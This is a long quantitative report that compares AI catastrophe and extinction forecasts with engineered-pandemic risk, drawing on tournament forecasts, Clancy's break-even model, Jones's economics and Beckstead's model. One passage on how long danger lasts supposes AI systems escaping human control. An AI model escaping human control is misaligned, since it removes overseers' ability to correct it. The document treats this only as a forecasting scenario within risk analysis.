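Both groups expected the danger from AI to arrive later than the danger from engineered pandemics. If the worst pandemics follow the same timetable as the milder ones, the superforecasters' factor for catastrophe is about 0.2 for the period up to 2030, 2.3 up to 2050 and 2.5 up to 2100. The experts' factors for the same periods are 0.7, 1.6 and 3.0 (own calculation). In 2022, both groups therefore probably thought AI was the smaller danger for the rest of the decade. Applying the factor for the century to a single year overstates the risk they saw in the early years and understates the risk they saw after 2050.

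### Does shared pessimism cancel out?

The best argument for using ratios is that they may be more reliable than the forecasts they come from. If a pessimistic forecaster overestimates the risks from AI and from pathogens by a factor of ten, their ratio is still correct. The same is true for any multiplier *k*, because if the true risks are *A* and *B*, then *kA*/*kB* = *A*/*B*. Forecasters with different values of *k* would disagree about the level of danger but could still agree on the factor.

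The tournament's results give this argument some support. In announcing them, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that predictions were highly correlated across topics, so people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

But correlation isn't enough for the argument to hold. Pessimism cancels out only if it raises both estimates by the same proportion. Suppose that whenever one person's AI estimate is 100 times another's, her pathogen estimate is ten times the other's. The two estimates always rise together, but her ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk is ten times as large.

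Comparing the two groups gives a rough test of whether dividing the AI forecast by the pathogen forecast cancels their disagreement. For catastrophe, most of it cancels. The experts' forecasts are 5.6 times the superforecasters' for AI and 4.7 times for pathogens, so the ratios of 3.0 and 2.5 are close. For extinction, the experts' forecasts are 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 100 times for pathogens (own calculation), so a large disagreement remains after dividing. The superforecasters end up with the higher factor, even though they gave lower chances of extinction from both causes.

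The spread of individual forecasts allows another test. If people differed only in their level of pessimism, forecasts for every risk would be equally spread out, because each person's *k* would scale all their forecasts equally. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) measured the spread by dividing the 95th percentile of the yearly forecasts by the 5th. The result was 489,000 for extinction through AI and 5,760 for extinction through nuclear war. Grilo had no individual forecasts for pathogens, so the test is indirect, but differences in general pessimism clearly don't fully explain the disagreement about AI.

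The argument is weakest for the experts, because different specialists gave the AI and pathogen figures, so one person's pessimism affects only one figure and cannot cancel in the ratio. A bias that both groups share because of how the organisers recruited them might still cancel. Readers commenting on the announcement noted from the full report that about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which devotes much of its attention to existential risk. They also noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and therefore more receptive to arguments for extinction, "especially from AI". If so, the selection raises the AI forecasts more than the pathogen forecasts, and the experts' factor is too high.

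For superforecasters, the overlap is much greater, though not complete. Hadshar separately gives the AI forecasts of respondents to the post-tournament survey, the source of the pathogen forecasts. In this group, the median forecast for extinction through AI was 0.225% rather than 0.38% for superforecasters, and 2% rather than 3% for experts. With these medians, the factor for extinction falls from 38 to 22.5 for superforecasters and from 3 to 2 for experts (own calculation).

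The denominator, the estimate for engineered pathogens, is even less stable. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction through an engineered pathogen was 0.1% before the tournament and later fell to 0.01%. With the earlier median, the factor would have been 3.8 instead of 38 (own calculation). Williams found that people leaving the study did not explain the drop, since those who completed both surveys also lowered their estimates. The superforecasters had debated AI for months between the two surveys, but nobody had discussed these pathogen questions with them, so it is hard to tell what they had learned.

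Forecasts of specific biological dangers add to the doubt. Forecasters estimated how many times a bioweapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. The biosecurity experts' median was zero both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.15 and 0.038. The superforecasters were therefore more worried about large attacks, even though the experts were more worried about engineered pandemics as a whole. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for specific causes. She also suggests that the experts may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen, in which case the same event would count in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

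### A ratio of medians is not the median ratio

Even if every participant had answered both questions, dividing the medians would not necessarily give the typical person's factor. Consider three invented forecasters.

| | AI | Pathogens | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Median | 2% | 0.5% | 20 |

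Dividing the medians, 2% by 0.5%, gives a ratio of 4, but two of the three forecasters think AI is 20 times as dangerous and none thinks it is 4 times as dangerous. The pessimism argument assumes that everyone has the same ratio, in which case the two methods agree. Otherwise, an analyst needs each forecaster's answers to both questions.

The ratio of AI risk to engineered-pandemic risk is undefined for forecasters who put the pandemic risk at zero. Clancy's chart of the answers shows that about a tenth of superforecasters gave a 0.0% chance, or close to it, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Grilo found that seven of 163 forecasts for extinction through AI were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. He left these out of his averages because no one can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and he supposed that the forecasters meant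 the risk was astronomically low.

The remaining 156 answers vary widely. Grilo expresses them as yearly risks. Converted back to risks over the whole period up to 2100, the 5th percentile is about one in a million, the median is 1% and the 95th percentile is 37% (own calculation). The most pessimistic forecaster gave about 92%.

The estimate depends heavily on how the forecasts are averaged. Grilo's median yearly risk is 0.0129%. The mean is 0.120%, nine times as high, because a few very large forecasts pull it up. The geometric mean, which gives large forecasts less influence by averaging logarithms, is 0.0055%. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since it gives the overall probability under that belief. They would then need the mean for pathogens too, and one more respondent could drastically change an average of seven experts' answers.

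When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range questions in 2025, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This supports using a group's median on questions about the next few years, but it is little evidence on whether to divide two medians for 2100.

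### Are the 2022 forecasts out of date?

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2025 check shows how much they underestimated later AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

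| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI forecasts, and therefore the factor, may be too low, at least for people whose forecasts were low because they expected slow progress. Hadshar lists doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive in time among the main arguments for low risk. But there is no known way to convert faster progress on tests into a number of deaths, and the participants who predicted the near future best did not share a particular view of the long-term risk.

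The participants' conditional forecasts give some idea of how much a shift in timing alone would change the factor. The later survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), described as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, superforecasters raised their median forecast for human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts from 2% to 6%. If the pathogen forecasts stayed the same, the factor for extinction would rise from 22.5 to 100 for superforecasters and from 2 to 6 for experts (own calculation).

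Those increases, 4.4-fold and threefold, are not forecasts, and the actual increase could be larger, since AGI in 2030 would leave 40 more years for something to go wrong before 2100 than AGI in 2070. But advanced AI could also make engineered pandemics more likely, which would raise the denominator and reduce the factor. The survey question also left extinction undefined, while the tournament defined it as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

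Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle which group was right about extinction. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, points out that survival would barely favour a forecast of 0.4% over one of 3%. By Bayes' rule, it would raise the odds on the superforecasters' 0.4% by less than 3% (own calculation).

In 2025 the institute announced a panel of experts who would make repeated predictions about AI progress. New forecasts could update the factor, but the same people would have to forecast both AI and engineered pandemics, with the same severity and dates.

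### Newer surveys and what they count as harm

More recent surveys of AI risk often cover other harms as well as death. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 people concerned about it discussed their disagreement in April and May 2023. The two groups' median forecasts that AI would have severe negative effects within a thousand years were fairly close, at 30% and 40%. But "severe negative effects" included very low self-reported wellbeing as well as extinction and major falls in population, so widespread misery would count even if AI had killed nobody.

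The same difficulty affects the largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level severity scale and estimated how likely each was to reach the top level, "catastrophic", within five years.

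The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of doing so if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical safety measures in place, all 24 risks stayed above 5%. These numbers look far more alarming than those from the tournament, where the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

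The tournament and the Delphi study define "catastrophic" very differently. In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, an outcome is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The Delphi threshold for deaths is about 800 times lower, and an event can qualify without any deaths. Treating a million deaths as equal to $100 billion implies a value of $100,000 per life (own calculation), so a large financial loss can reach the top level much more easily than a deadly disaster can.

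Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. They also describe the percentages as summaries of the experts' beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. They had a sensible reason for using such a scale, since they wanted to rank risks as different as false information and cyberattacks, and a death count would miss most of the harm from some of them.

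Estimating mortality requires the probability of each death toll, which the combined scale doesn't record. With the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities spread evenly over the five years, the annual mortality risk would be zero if all the catastrophic outcomes were financial or political, about 0.0005% if each killed exactly a million people, and 0.43% if each killed a tenth of humanity (own calculation). Clancy's lowest break-even value, 0.12%, is well inside that range, so the experts' answer is compatible with either decision.

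Adding up the 24 risks would make the problem worse because they overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could fall under either dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks. The study also covers only AI, so it has no rating of engineered pandemics on the same scale to use as the denominator. Using the tournament's pathogen forecast instead would compare any loss above $100 billion with the deaths of 800 million people.

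## The product: an AI mortality figure with a zero baseline

Each annual mortality risk for AI in the table is Clancy's *d*, his estimate of the added yearly risk from engineered pandemics, multiplied by the tournament's ratio of expected deaths, which is 4.1 for superforecasters and 3.0 for experts. Clancy did not do this multiplication, so the AI figures and the totals are this report's own calculations.

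| Annual mortality risk | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics, increase (*d*) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| AI, scaled from the increase | 0.009% | 0.116% |
| Total of these two | 0.011% | 0.154% |
| Engineered pandemics, full level | 0.0041% | 0.0460% |
| AI, scaled from the full level, zero baseline | 0.017% | 0.138% |
| Total of *d* and this AI figure | 0.019% | 0.177% |

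In a population of 8.05 billion, the experts' 0.116% means about 9.3 million expected deaths a year, close to Covid-19's toll in 2021. The superforecasters' 0.009% means about 690,000. The total includes pandemic deaths because the calculation assumes that a year of science brings forward both AI and pandemic dangers, so the benefits of that year have to outweigh the two combined.

Clancy's break-even value is 0.1545% in his simple model and 0.1315% in the realistic health model, and his most cautious value is 0.12%. The superforecasters' total of 0.011% is less than a tenth of the lowest value, so adding AI does not change their result. The experts' total of 0.154% is above the two lower values and only 0.0005 percentage points below the highest, a margin far too small to be meaningful. Clancy's appendix has a discrepancy in the yearly chance of a pandemic, and using 0.53% instead of 0.58%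 would by itself lower the experts' total to 0.146%.

It is more useful to find the factor that would change the decision. With the experts' *d*, the total reaches 0.12% at a factor of 2.1, 0.1315% at 2.4 and 0.1545% at 3.0. With the superforecasters' *d*, reaching even 0.12% takes a factor of 56 (own calculation). The answer is therefore uncertain with the experts' forecasts, but with the superforecasters' it would change only if AI were more than 50 times as deadly as engineered pandemics.

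Choosing the wrong ratio can reverse even the superforecasters' result. Using their extinction ratio of 38 instead of 4.1 with the full pandemic level gives a total of 0.158%, which is above every break-even value (own calculation).

Weighting the two totals by Clancy's odds of three to one in favour of the superforecasters gives 0.047%, or 0.058% with a zero baseline (own calculation). Both figures are less than half the lowest break-even value, so a reader who accepts his odds would still favour faster science if they considered only mortality.

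### What the zero baseline adds

The two AI rows in the table differ only in their baseline. Scaling the increase implicitly assumes a level of existing AI risk. Multiplying the experts' *d* by 3 gives the same result as multiplying the full level, 0.0460%, by 3 and then subtracting three times the pandemic baseline of 0.0075%. The implied baseline AI risk is therefore 0.0225% a year. Setting it to zero raises the experts' AI figure from 0.116% to 0.138% and their total from 0.154% to 0.177%, which is above all three break-even values.

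The experts' AI forecasts suggest that the hidden baseline is about right for the 2020s. They gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, or 0.05% a year. If such a catastrophe kills 40% of humanity on average, as their forecasts for 2100 imply when combined with Clancy's death shares, the mortality risk is 0.020% a year. For superforecasters, the same method gives 0.0005%, far below the 0.008% that scaling their *d* subtracts (own calculation). Zero therefore approximated the superforecasters' view of the current danger well in 2022, but not the experts' view.

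The fact that AI has not yet killed people on a large scale does not justify a zero baseline. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% every year, ten years would still pass without one about 90% of the time (own calculation). If each catastrophe killed 40% of humanity, that risk would be several times the break-even values.

A baseline can mean the risk before a policy is adopted or the risk in the same future year if nobody adopts it. Clancy uses the first meaning for pandemics when he subtracts today's level. He can treat the two as nearly the same because he assumes that pausing science delays the whole jump in pandemic risk. With AI, the risk today may be close to zero while the risk in 2040 without the policy is large. A decision should subtract the second figure, which we can't learn from evidence about the present.

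### When zero is cautious and when it is wrong

Setting the baseline to zero is cautious for someone who wants to show that a policy is safe. If the total stays below the break-even value even then, subtracting a realistic baseline can only lower it further. The superforecasters' total of 0.019% passes this test with room to spare, since it is less than a sixth of 0.12%. (The test still takes the factor and the anchor as given.)

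The reasoning does not work in the other direction, since the experts' total may exceed the break-even value only because of the zero baseline. To conclude from 0.177% that faster science does more harm than good, an analyst would have to show that science adds most of the AI risk.

For academic science, that is doubtful, because large laboratories outside universities drive progress in AI. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Clancy's colleagues Berger and Oehlsen describe "very strong commercial incentives" to advance the capabilities of AI models, and see little need for philanthropists to add to those incentives. If companies would build the same systems at almost the same time anyway, a programme that improves peer review adds very little AI risk, even if the total AI risk is large.

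The analyst can replace the zero baseline with an explicit share. Let *s* be the share of AI risk that arrives a year later if science pauses for a year. The experts' total is then:

**0.0385% + *s* × 0.138%**

The total reaches 0.12% when *s* is 59%, 0.1315% when *s* is 67% and 0.1545% when *s* is 84% (own calculation). So even someone who accepts the experts' forecasts and the factor of 3 must also believe that academic science controls the timing of more than half the danger from AI to reach 0.12%. If *s* were 10%, the total would be only 0.052%. A subsidy for AI data centres should have a much higher *s* than a grant for better peer review, so the two need different mortality figures.

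A risk that a pause in science cannot delay still reduces the benefits of science. Clancy considers a case in which the time of perils has already begun. In his simple model, an unavoidable danger of 0.132% a year lowers the return on science from 331 to 251 times that of a cash gift, because fewer people live to enjoy the benefits. If a pause could delay that same danger, which would otherwise start at once, the net benefit of science would be zero. The experts' zero-baseline figure for AI is close to 0.132%. A risk of this size can either cancel the case for faster science or reduce its benefits by about a quarter, depending on whether a pause can delay it.

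Forecasters can also estimate added risk directly. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026 about deaths and other harms from AI. For many questions, respondents had to assume a particular scenario for AI progress. The difference between their answers for rapid and slower progress estimates how much danger the speed itself adds, so nobody has to assume a baseline of zero. The institute says this identifies the additional risk only partially. Even a perfect estimate would not determine the share *s*, because it would not show how far a given policy moves the world from one scenario to the other.

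### If the anchor cancels, why use it?

An obvious objection is that the pandemic forecast may contribute nothing. Suppose forecasters expect AI to kill a share *A* of humanity by 2100 and engineered pandemics to kill a share *B*. The factor is *A*/*B*. If the analyst has also derived the anchor from *B*, by multiplying it by some conversion rate *k*, then:

**(*A*/*B*) × (*B* × *k*) = *A* × *k***

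*B* drops out, leaving the AI forecast times a conversion rate, *k*. For experts, *B* is 1.6% and the full anchor is 0.0460% a year, so *k* is about 1/35. Multiplying their AI forecast of 4.8% by *k* gives 0.138% again.

Converting the AI forecasts directly would have given lower figures. Turning the AI experts' 12% chance of catastrophe and 3% chance of extinction into yearly rates over 77 years, then applying Clancy's death shares, gives an AI mortality risk of 0.065% a year, less than half the scaled figure. Adding the experts' *d* gives a total of 0.103%, below all three break-even values. For superforecasters, the direct figure is 0.0095%, compared with 0.017% for the zero-baseline product (own calculation).

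The anchor's size cancels, but Clancy's adjustments to it do not, so multiplying by a ratio applies each of them to AI. Placing all the extinction risk after 2037 may be reasonable for AI too. No AI forecast supports including disasters that kill 1–10% of humanity. Dividing the experts' 2100 forecasts by 0.70 is the hardest adjustment to defend, because it would mean estimating deaths from AI on the condition that AI has neither killed everyone nor transformed the economy.

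The cancellation also fails if the two *B*s differ. Combining Clancy's anchor with Williams's lower expert median for an engineered catastrophe raises the AI figure by about 14% (own calculation), although no forecast about AI has changed.

Scaling can improve an AI forecast if the anchor adds information the forecast lacks. Suppose there were good independent evidence about pandemic risk, and forecasters exaggerated pandemic and AI risk by the same proportion. Multiplying the independent pandemic estimate by the ratio of their AI forecast to their pandemic forecast would then correct the exaggeration in the AI estimate. Clancy's anchor cannot provide this correction because it comes from the same tournament as the scaling factor.

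Updating the anchor on new evidence can also make the product less accurate if the ratio is left unchanged. Berger and Oehlsen report that their organisation's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts Clancy used "badly underestimate" the danger in coming decades, partly because of evidence that became public later. Suppose the team is right and the experts' full anchor should be twice as high, 0.092%. An analyst who keeps the old factor of 3 will also double the AI figure, to 0.276%. But if the new evidence is about biology alone, the ratio should fall to 1.5 and the AI figure should stay at 0.138% (own calculation).

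Scaling makes more sense when the factor does not come from dividing two forecasts. A specialist might have no opinion on the absolute chance of an AI disaster but believe that AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. With no AI forecast to use directly, the AI estimate has to be calculated from the anchor, which here is the pathogen risk.

### A danger that lasts only a few years

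Clancy's *d* stays the same every year until the current regime ends. AI risk might instead be concentrated in the years when AI systems first become able to escape human control, and then decline, either because people have learned to manage them or because the catastrophe has already happened. A 3% chance of extinction through AI, the AI experts' median, is 0.04% a year if spread over 77 years. If concentrated in ten years, it is 0.30% a year, about twice the highest break-even value.

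The forecasts do not show as sharp a peak. The experts' answers for different dates imply a 0.24% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe between 2030 and 2050, and 0.15% after that. Assuming again that a catastrophe kills 40% of people on average, the mortality risk would be about 0.10% a year in the first period and 0.06% in the second (own calculation), a decline that a proportional estimate does not capture.

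Even if the danger did fall within a single decade, comparing 0.30% with Clancy's break-even values would be a mistake, because those values apply to a lasting danger, where a one-year delay means everyone spends one year less exposed. Delaying a ten-year danger doesn't shorten it, so people still face the full 3% risk. The 3% who die would each gain about one year of life, which averages 0.03 years per person. Someone with 40 years left to live would gain about 0.12 years from a one-year delay to a permanent danger of 0.30% a year. Ignoring later generations, delaying the ten-year danger is therefore worth as much as delaying a lasting risk of roughly 0.075% a year (own calculation), which is below every break-even value.

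This changes if people use the delay to make AI safer. Reducing the total risk from 3% to 2.7% would add another 0.12 years of life per person, four times the gain from postponement alone (own calculation). The value of a pause would then depend mainly on how much safety researchers could reduce the risk in a year, which Clancy's *d* does not measure.

### AI catastrophe is already in the discount rate

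Clancy's model uses the 2% yearly chance that the current regime ends as a discount rate, and transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of it. He based the 1.6% on estimates from a panel at Open Philanthropy, whose members put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. A rate of 1.6% a year corresponds to a 27.5% chance by 2043, the middle of that range.

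If AI killed everyone in 2045, the current regime would end, and his model would stop counting wellbeing from that year on. Adding those deaths to *d* as well would count them twice.

There are two easy ways to correct the arithmetic. Extinction accounts for 62.5% of the deaths in the experts' AI figure, or 0.086 percentage points of the 0.138%. One option is to keep these deaths in the mortality risk and lower the 2% rate by the same amount, to about 1.91%, which would change the results little. The other is to remove extinction from the mortality figure, which would reduce the experts' zero-baseline total from 0.177% to 0.090% (own calculation). But that would imply that faster science hastens the smaller AI disasters and has no effect on the largest, and it is hard to see why that would be true.

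The double counting points to a larger conflict between the two calculations. Clancy assumes that science does not affect when the current regime ends, but using a zero baseline means assuming that a year of science brings forward all the danger from AI. A policy that did so would presumably bring forward AI's benefits too, such as new medicines or much faster economic growth, and Clancy's break-even values exclude those benefits. His values therefore apply only if faster science does not hasten AI, in which case AI adds nothing to *d*.

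### What a mortality average leaves out

*d* leaves out the later generations lost in an extinction, so anyone who adds AI to *d* also needs to add it to Clancy's separate extinction term.

An average mortality figure can obscure a large rise in extinction risk. With the superforecasters' numbers, adding AI raises total mortality only to 0.011%, still far below the break-even value, but makes extinction 39 times as likely as it is from pandemics alone. Clancy puts the extinction risk from pandemics at 0.00016% a year, and applying the superforecasters' extinction factor of 38 adds about 0.006% for AI. In the realistic health model, the value of the future at which a pause becomes the better choice falls from about 19,000 years of present wellbeing to less than 500 (own calculation), and many people who would reject the first figure as absurdly high would accept the second.

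This result again assumes that a year of science brings all of AI's extinction risk a year closer. If only 10% of the risk depends on science, the threshold is nearly 4,000 years (own calculation). Assuming a zero baseline therefore matters far more for extinction than for expected deaths, at least with the superforecasters' forecasts.

Berger and Oehlsen see "no principled reason" to set such extreme outcomes aside just because they are hard to forecast. Their foundation decided to devote about a fifth of its spending on improving science to work that also helps biosecurity, instead of trying to settle the question with a break-even value. It believes that share is enough to make the whole programme reduce biological risk.

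### Starting from the AI risk itself

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to make it less dangerous. He directly assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, with the risk arising once, at the end of about ten years, so he needs neither the ratio nor the baseline. He deliberately chose a low figure, since the median answer in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

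Jones then prices the risk as US agencies price the risk of road accidents or pollution. The agencies value an average American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so the $100,000 spread over one or two decades is roughly 5–10% of income each year.

How much of this is worth spending depends on whether the money reduces the risk. In his model, if *s* now stands for the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

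***s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones takes 0.01 as a low value. The risk is 1%. The value of life is $10 million, or roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so even a weak safety programme could justify spending almost 2% of GDP a year.

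In his fuller model, Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level falls to 8.3%. When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random, with initial risks between 0% and 2%, the best level averages above 8%. Some combinations justify no spending, mainly those with a low risk and ineffective measures. Jones gives no value to future generations in any of these results.

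Jones introduces the argument by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He argues that a similar effort would be reasonable against a risk at least as large. The 0.3% figure is close to the US death rate, since 1.3 million deaths among some 335 million Americans is 0.39%. It doesn't fit the world as a whole, where the 7 million recorded deaths he cites are less than 0.1% of the population (own calculation).

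The comparison is only a rough measure of what people are willing to pay. The 0.3% counts deaths that happened *despite* the lockdowns, so the danger people were paying to avoid was larger. The pandemic was also short, and Jones says there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two co-authors calculated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. Scaling each figure in proportion to a 1% risk gives 13% or 64% of a year's GDP (own calculation), so the estimate can differ almost fivefold depending on whether it is based on what people did or on a model. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones concludes only that it is easy to justify spending "fairly large amounts" to prevent mass death.

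Jones uses Covid-19 as an illustration, not as an anchor to scale. He chooses 1% for the risk from AI on other grounds, so a mistake about Covid-19 would weaken the illustration but leave his model unchanged. In Clancy's scaled estimate, a mistake in *d* would carry over to the product.

Jones's figure of a 1% risk over ten years is an annual mortality risk of 0.10%, between the experts' direct figure of 0.065% and their scaled figure of 0.116%. Over 20 years, the annual risk is 0.05% (own calculation). The period is uncertain because Jones writes of catastrophic risks "over the next decade" in the March 2025 draft, but "the next decade or two" in the published abstract.

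Starting directly from the probability of an AI disaster makes the uncertainty plain but does not reduce it. In conference slides discussing Jones's paper, the economist Danial Lashkari (2023, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*) praises the analysis as simple and transparent, and notes "huge uncertainty" about its parameters. *The Economics of p(doom)* starts the same way and reaches a more extreme answer. It finds that even with a probability as low as Yann LeCun's, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year. One reason for the gap is that the payment in that paper continues forever and buys complete safety, while Jones's spending lasts about a decade and removes only part of the risk.

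*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, groups AI with other human-made risks. It uses expert opinion to narrow the range of plausible risk levels, then calculates the benefit of halving all these risks together and varies the main assumptions. This avoids having to choose a factor, but the result can't be used to decide how much of the money should go to AI.

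Jones can ignore the baseline because he is asking how much to spend on safety. That spending acts on the whole danger, whoever created it, so the correct input is the full level of risk, except for any part that no spending can remove. Someone deciding whether to accelerate AI needs to weigh the added risk against the added benefits. Jones studied that choice in an earlier paper, where AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that people might accept relatively large risks if AI also lowered mortality from other causes.

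## Leaving the ratio open: Open Philanthropy's comparison of AI with all other risks

An analyst who multiplies an anchor risk by a ratio of forecasts must either defend the ratio or leave it as a variable and calculate what each value would imply for the decision. Open Philanthropy took the second approach eight years before Clancy's report, when it was deciding which areas of science to fund. In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) asked whether faster progress in AI would make human extinction more or less likely. He published the post on 30 September 2015 on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. The title is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for speeding up some technologies relative to others.

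If advanced AI comes sooner, people have less time to learn how to make it safe. But safe AI could protect humanity from wars and pandemics, so an earlier arrival would mean fewer years of exposure to those dangers. Beckstead's model compares the two effects.

### The model

His inputs come from an informal survey at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the participants' median guesses and advises taking them "with a grain of salt".

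| Cause | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Any cause | 19% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |

Beckstead subtracts AI's 5% from the total of 19%, which leaves 14 percentage points for all other risks. He spreads these evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumes that safe advanced AI would make the other risks negligible as soon as it arrived. Speeding up AI by one year would then avoid 14/85, or about 0.165 percentage points, of other risk (Beckstead writes 0.164). To cancel that gain, AI risk would have to rise from 5% to 5.165%, a proportional increase of 3.29%. For a speed-up of ten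 years, the break-even increase is 32.9%.

Beckstead's model does not include an estimate of how much speeding up AI would raise AI risk, because he could think of no simple and reasonable way to calculate it. He gives only an example, in which 20 more years of safety research would halve AI risk from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of speed-up would then add an average of 0.125 percentage points of AI risk. That is less than the 0.164 points by which it would reduce other risks, so on these figures faster AI makes extinction slightly less likely.

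The result reverses easily. If researchers needed less than about 15 years to halve the risk, instead of 20, speeding up AI would do more harm than good. Nanotechnology accounts for 5.5 of the 14 points. If a reader thinks those fears were exaggerated and removes them, the saving falls to 0.10 points a year (own calculation). That is below 0.125, so slower AI would be better.

### Replacing the survey with a variable

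Beckstead had little confidence in the survey and guessed that the conference had attracted unusually worried people. He therefore added a second table, in which readers supply their own ratio of AI risk to all other risks combined. Call this ratio *r*, and let *R* be the total of the other risks. A speed-up of *x* years avoids *R* × *x*/85 of other risk, and AI risk is *r* × *R*. Dividing the first by the second gives the proportional rise in AI risk that would cancel the gain:

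**break-even increase = *x* / (85 × *r*)**

*R* has dropped out, so a reader can use the formula without knowing how large any of the risks are.

In the row for a ratio of 0.3, AI risk is 0.3 times as large as the other risks. One year of speed-up avoids 1/85, or 1.176%, of the other risks. The same amount of danger is a larger share of AI risk, 1.176% divided by 0.3, or 3.92%. Five years avoid 5.88% of the other risks, which equals 19.61% of AI risk, and ten years avoid 11.76%, which equals 39.22%. All three percentages of AI risk match Beckstead's.

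| Ratio of AI risk to all other risks | 1 year sooner | 5 years sooner | 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.59% | 1.18% |
| 3 | 0.39% | 1.96% | 3.92% |
| 1 | 1.18% | 5.88% | 11.76% |
| 0.3 | 3.92% | 19.61% | 39.22% |
| 0.1 | 11.76% | 58.82% | 117.65% |

The survey's own ratio, 5 to 14, is 0.36.

Like Clancy's break-even values for science, these percentages are thresholds, not estimates of AI risk or upper bounds on it. Multiplying Clancy's *d* by 3 gives the wrong mortality figure if the true factor is 10, but the row for a ratio of 3 is correct whatever the true ratio is, because it only shows what else someone who believes in that ratio would have to believe.

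The formula can also be solved for *r*. In Beckstead's example, a year of research removes 0.125 of 5 points of AI risk, or 2.5% of it. The break-even increase for one year equals 2.5% when *r* is 0.47 (own calculation). Anyone who accepts that pace of research should want faster AI only if they think AI is less than about half as dangerous as all other risks combined.

### Which disagreements matter

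The strongest reason to leave the ratio open is that doing so shows which disagreements affect the decision. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts rated extinction through AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, but they also gave higher chances of extinction from other causes. Subtracting medians as Beckstead does gives an AI risk roughly 0.7 times all other risks for superforecasters and roughly equal to them for experts. Over the 78 years from 2022, the break-even increase for one year of speed-up is 1.8% for superforecasters and 1.3% for experts (own calculation). Both are below the 2.5% in Beckstead's example, so if his pace of research is right, slower AI is safer on both groups' forecasts. For this decision, the two groups would do better to argue about how much a year of preparation achieves than about how likely extinction is.

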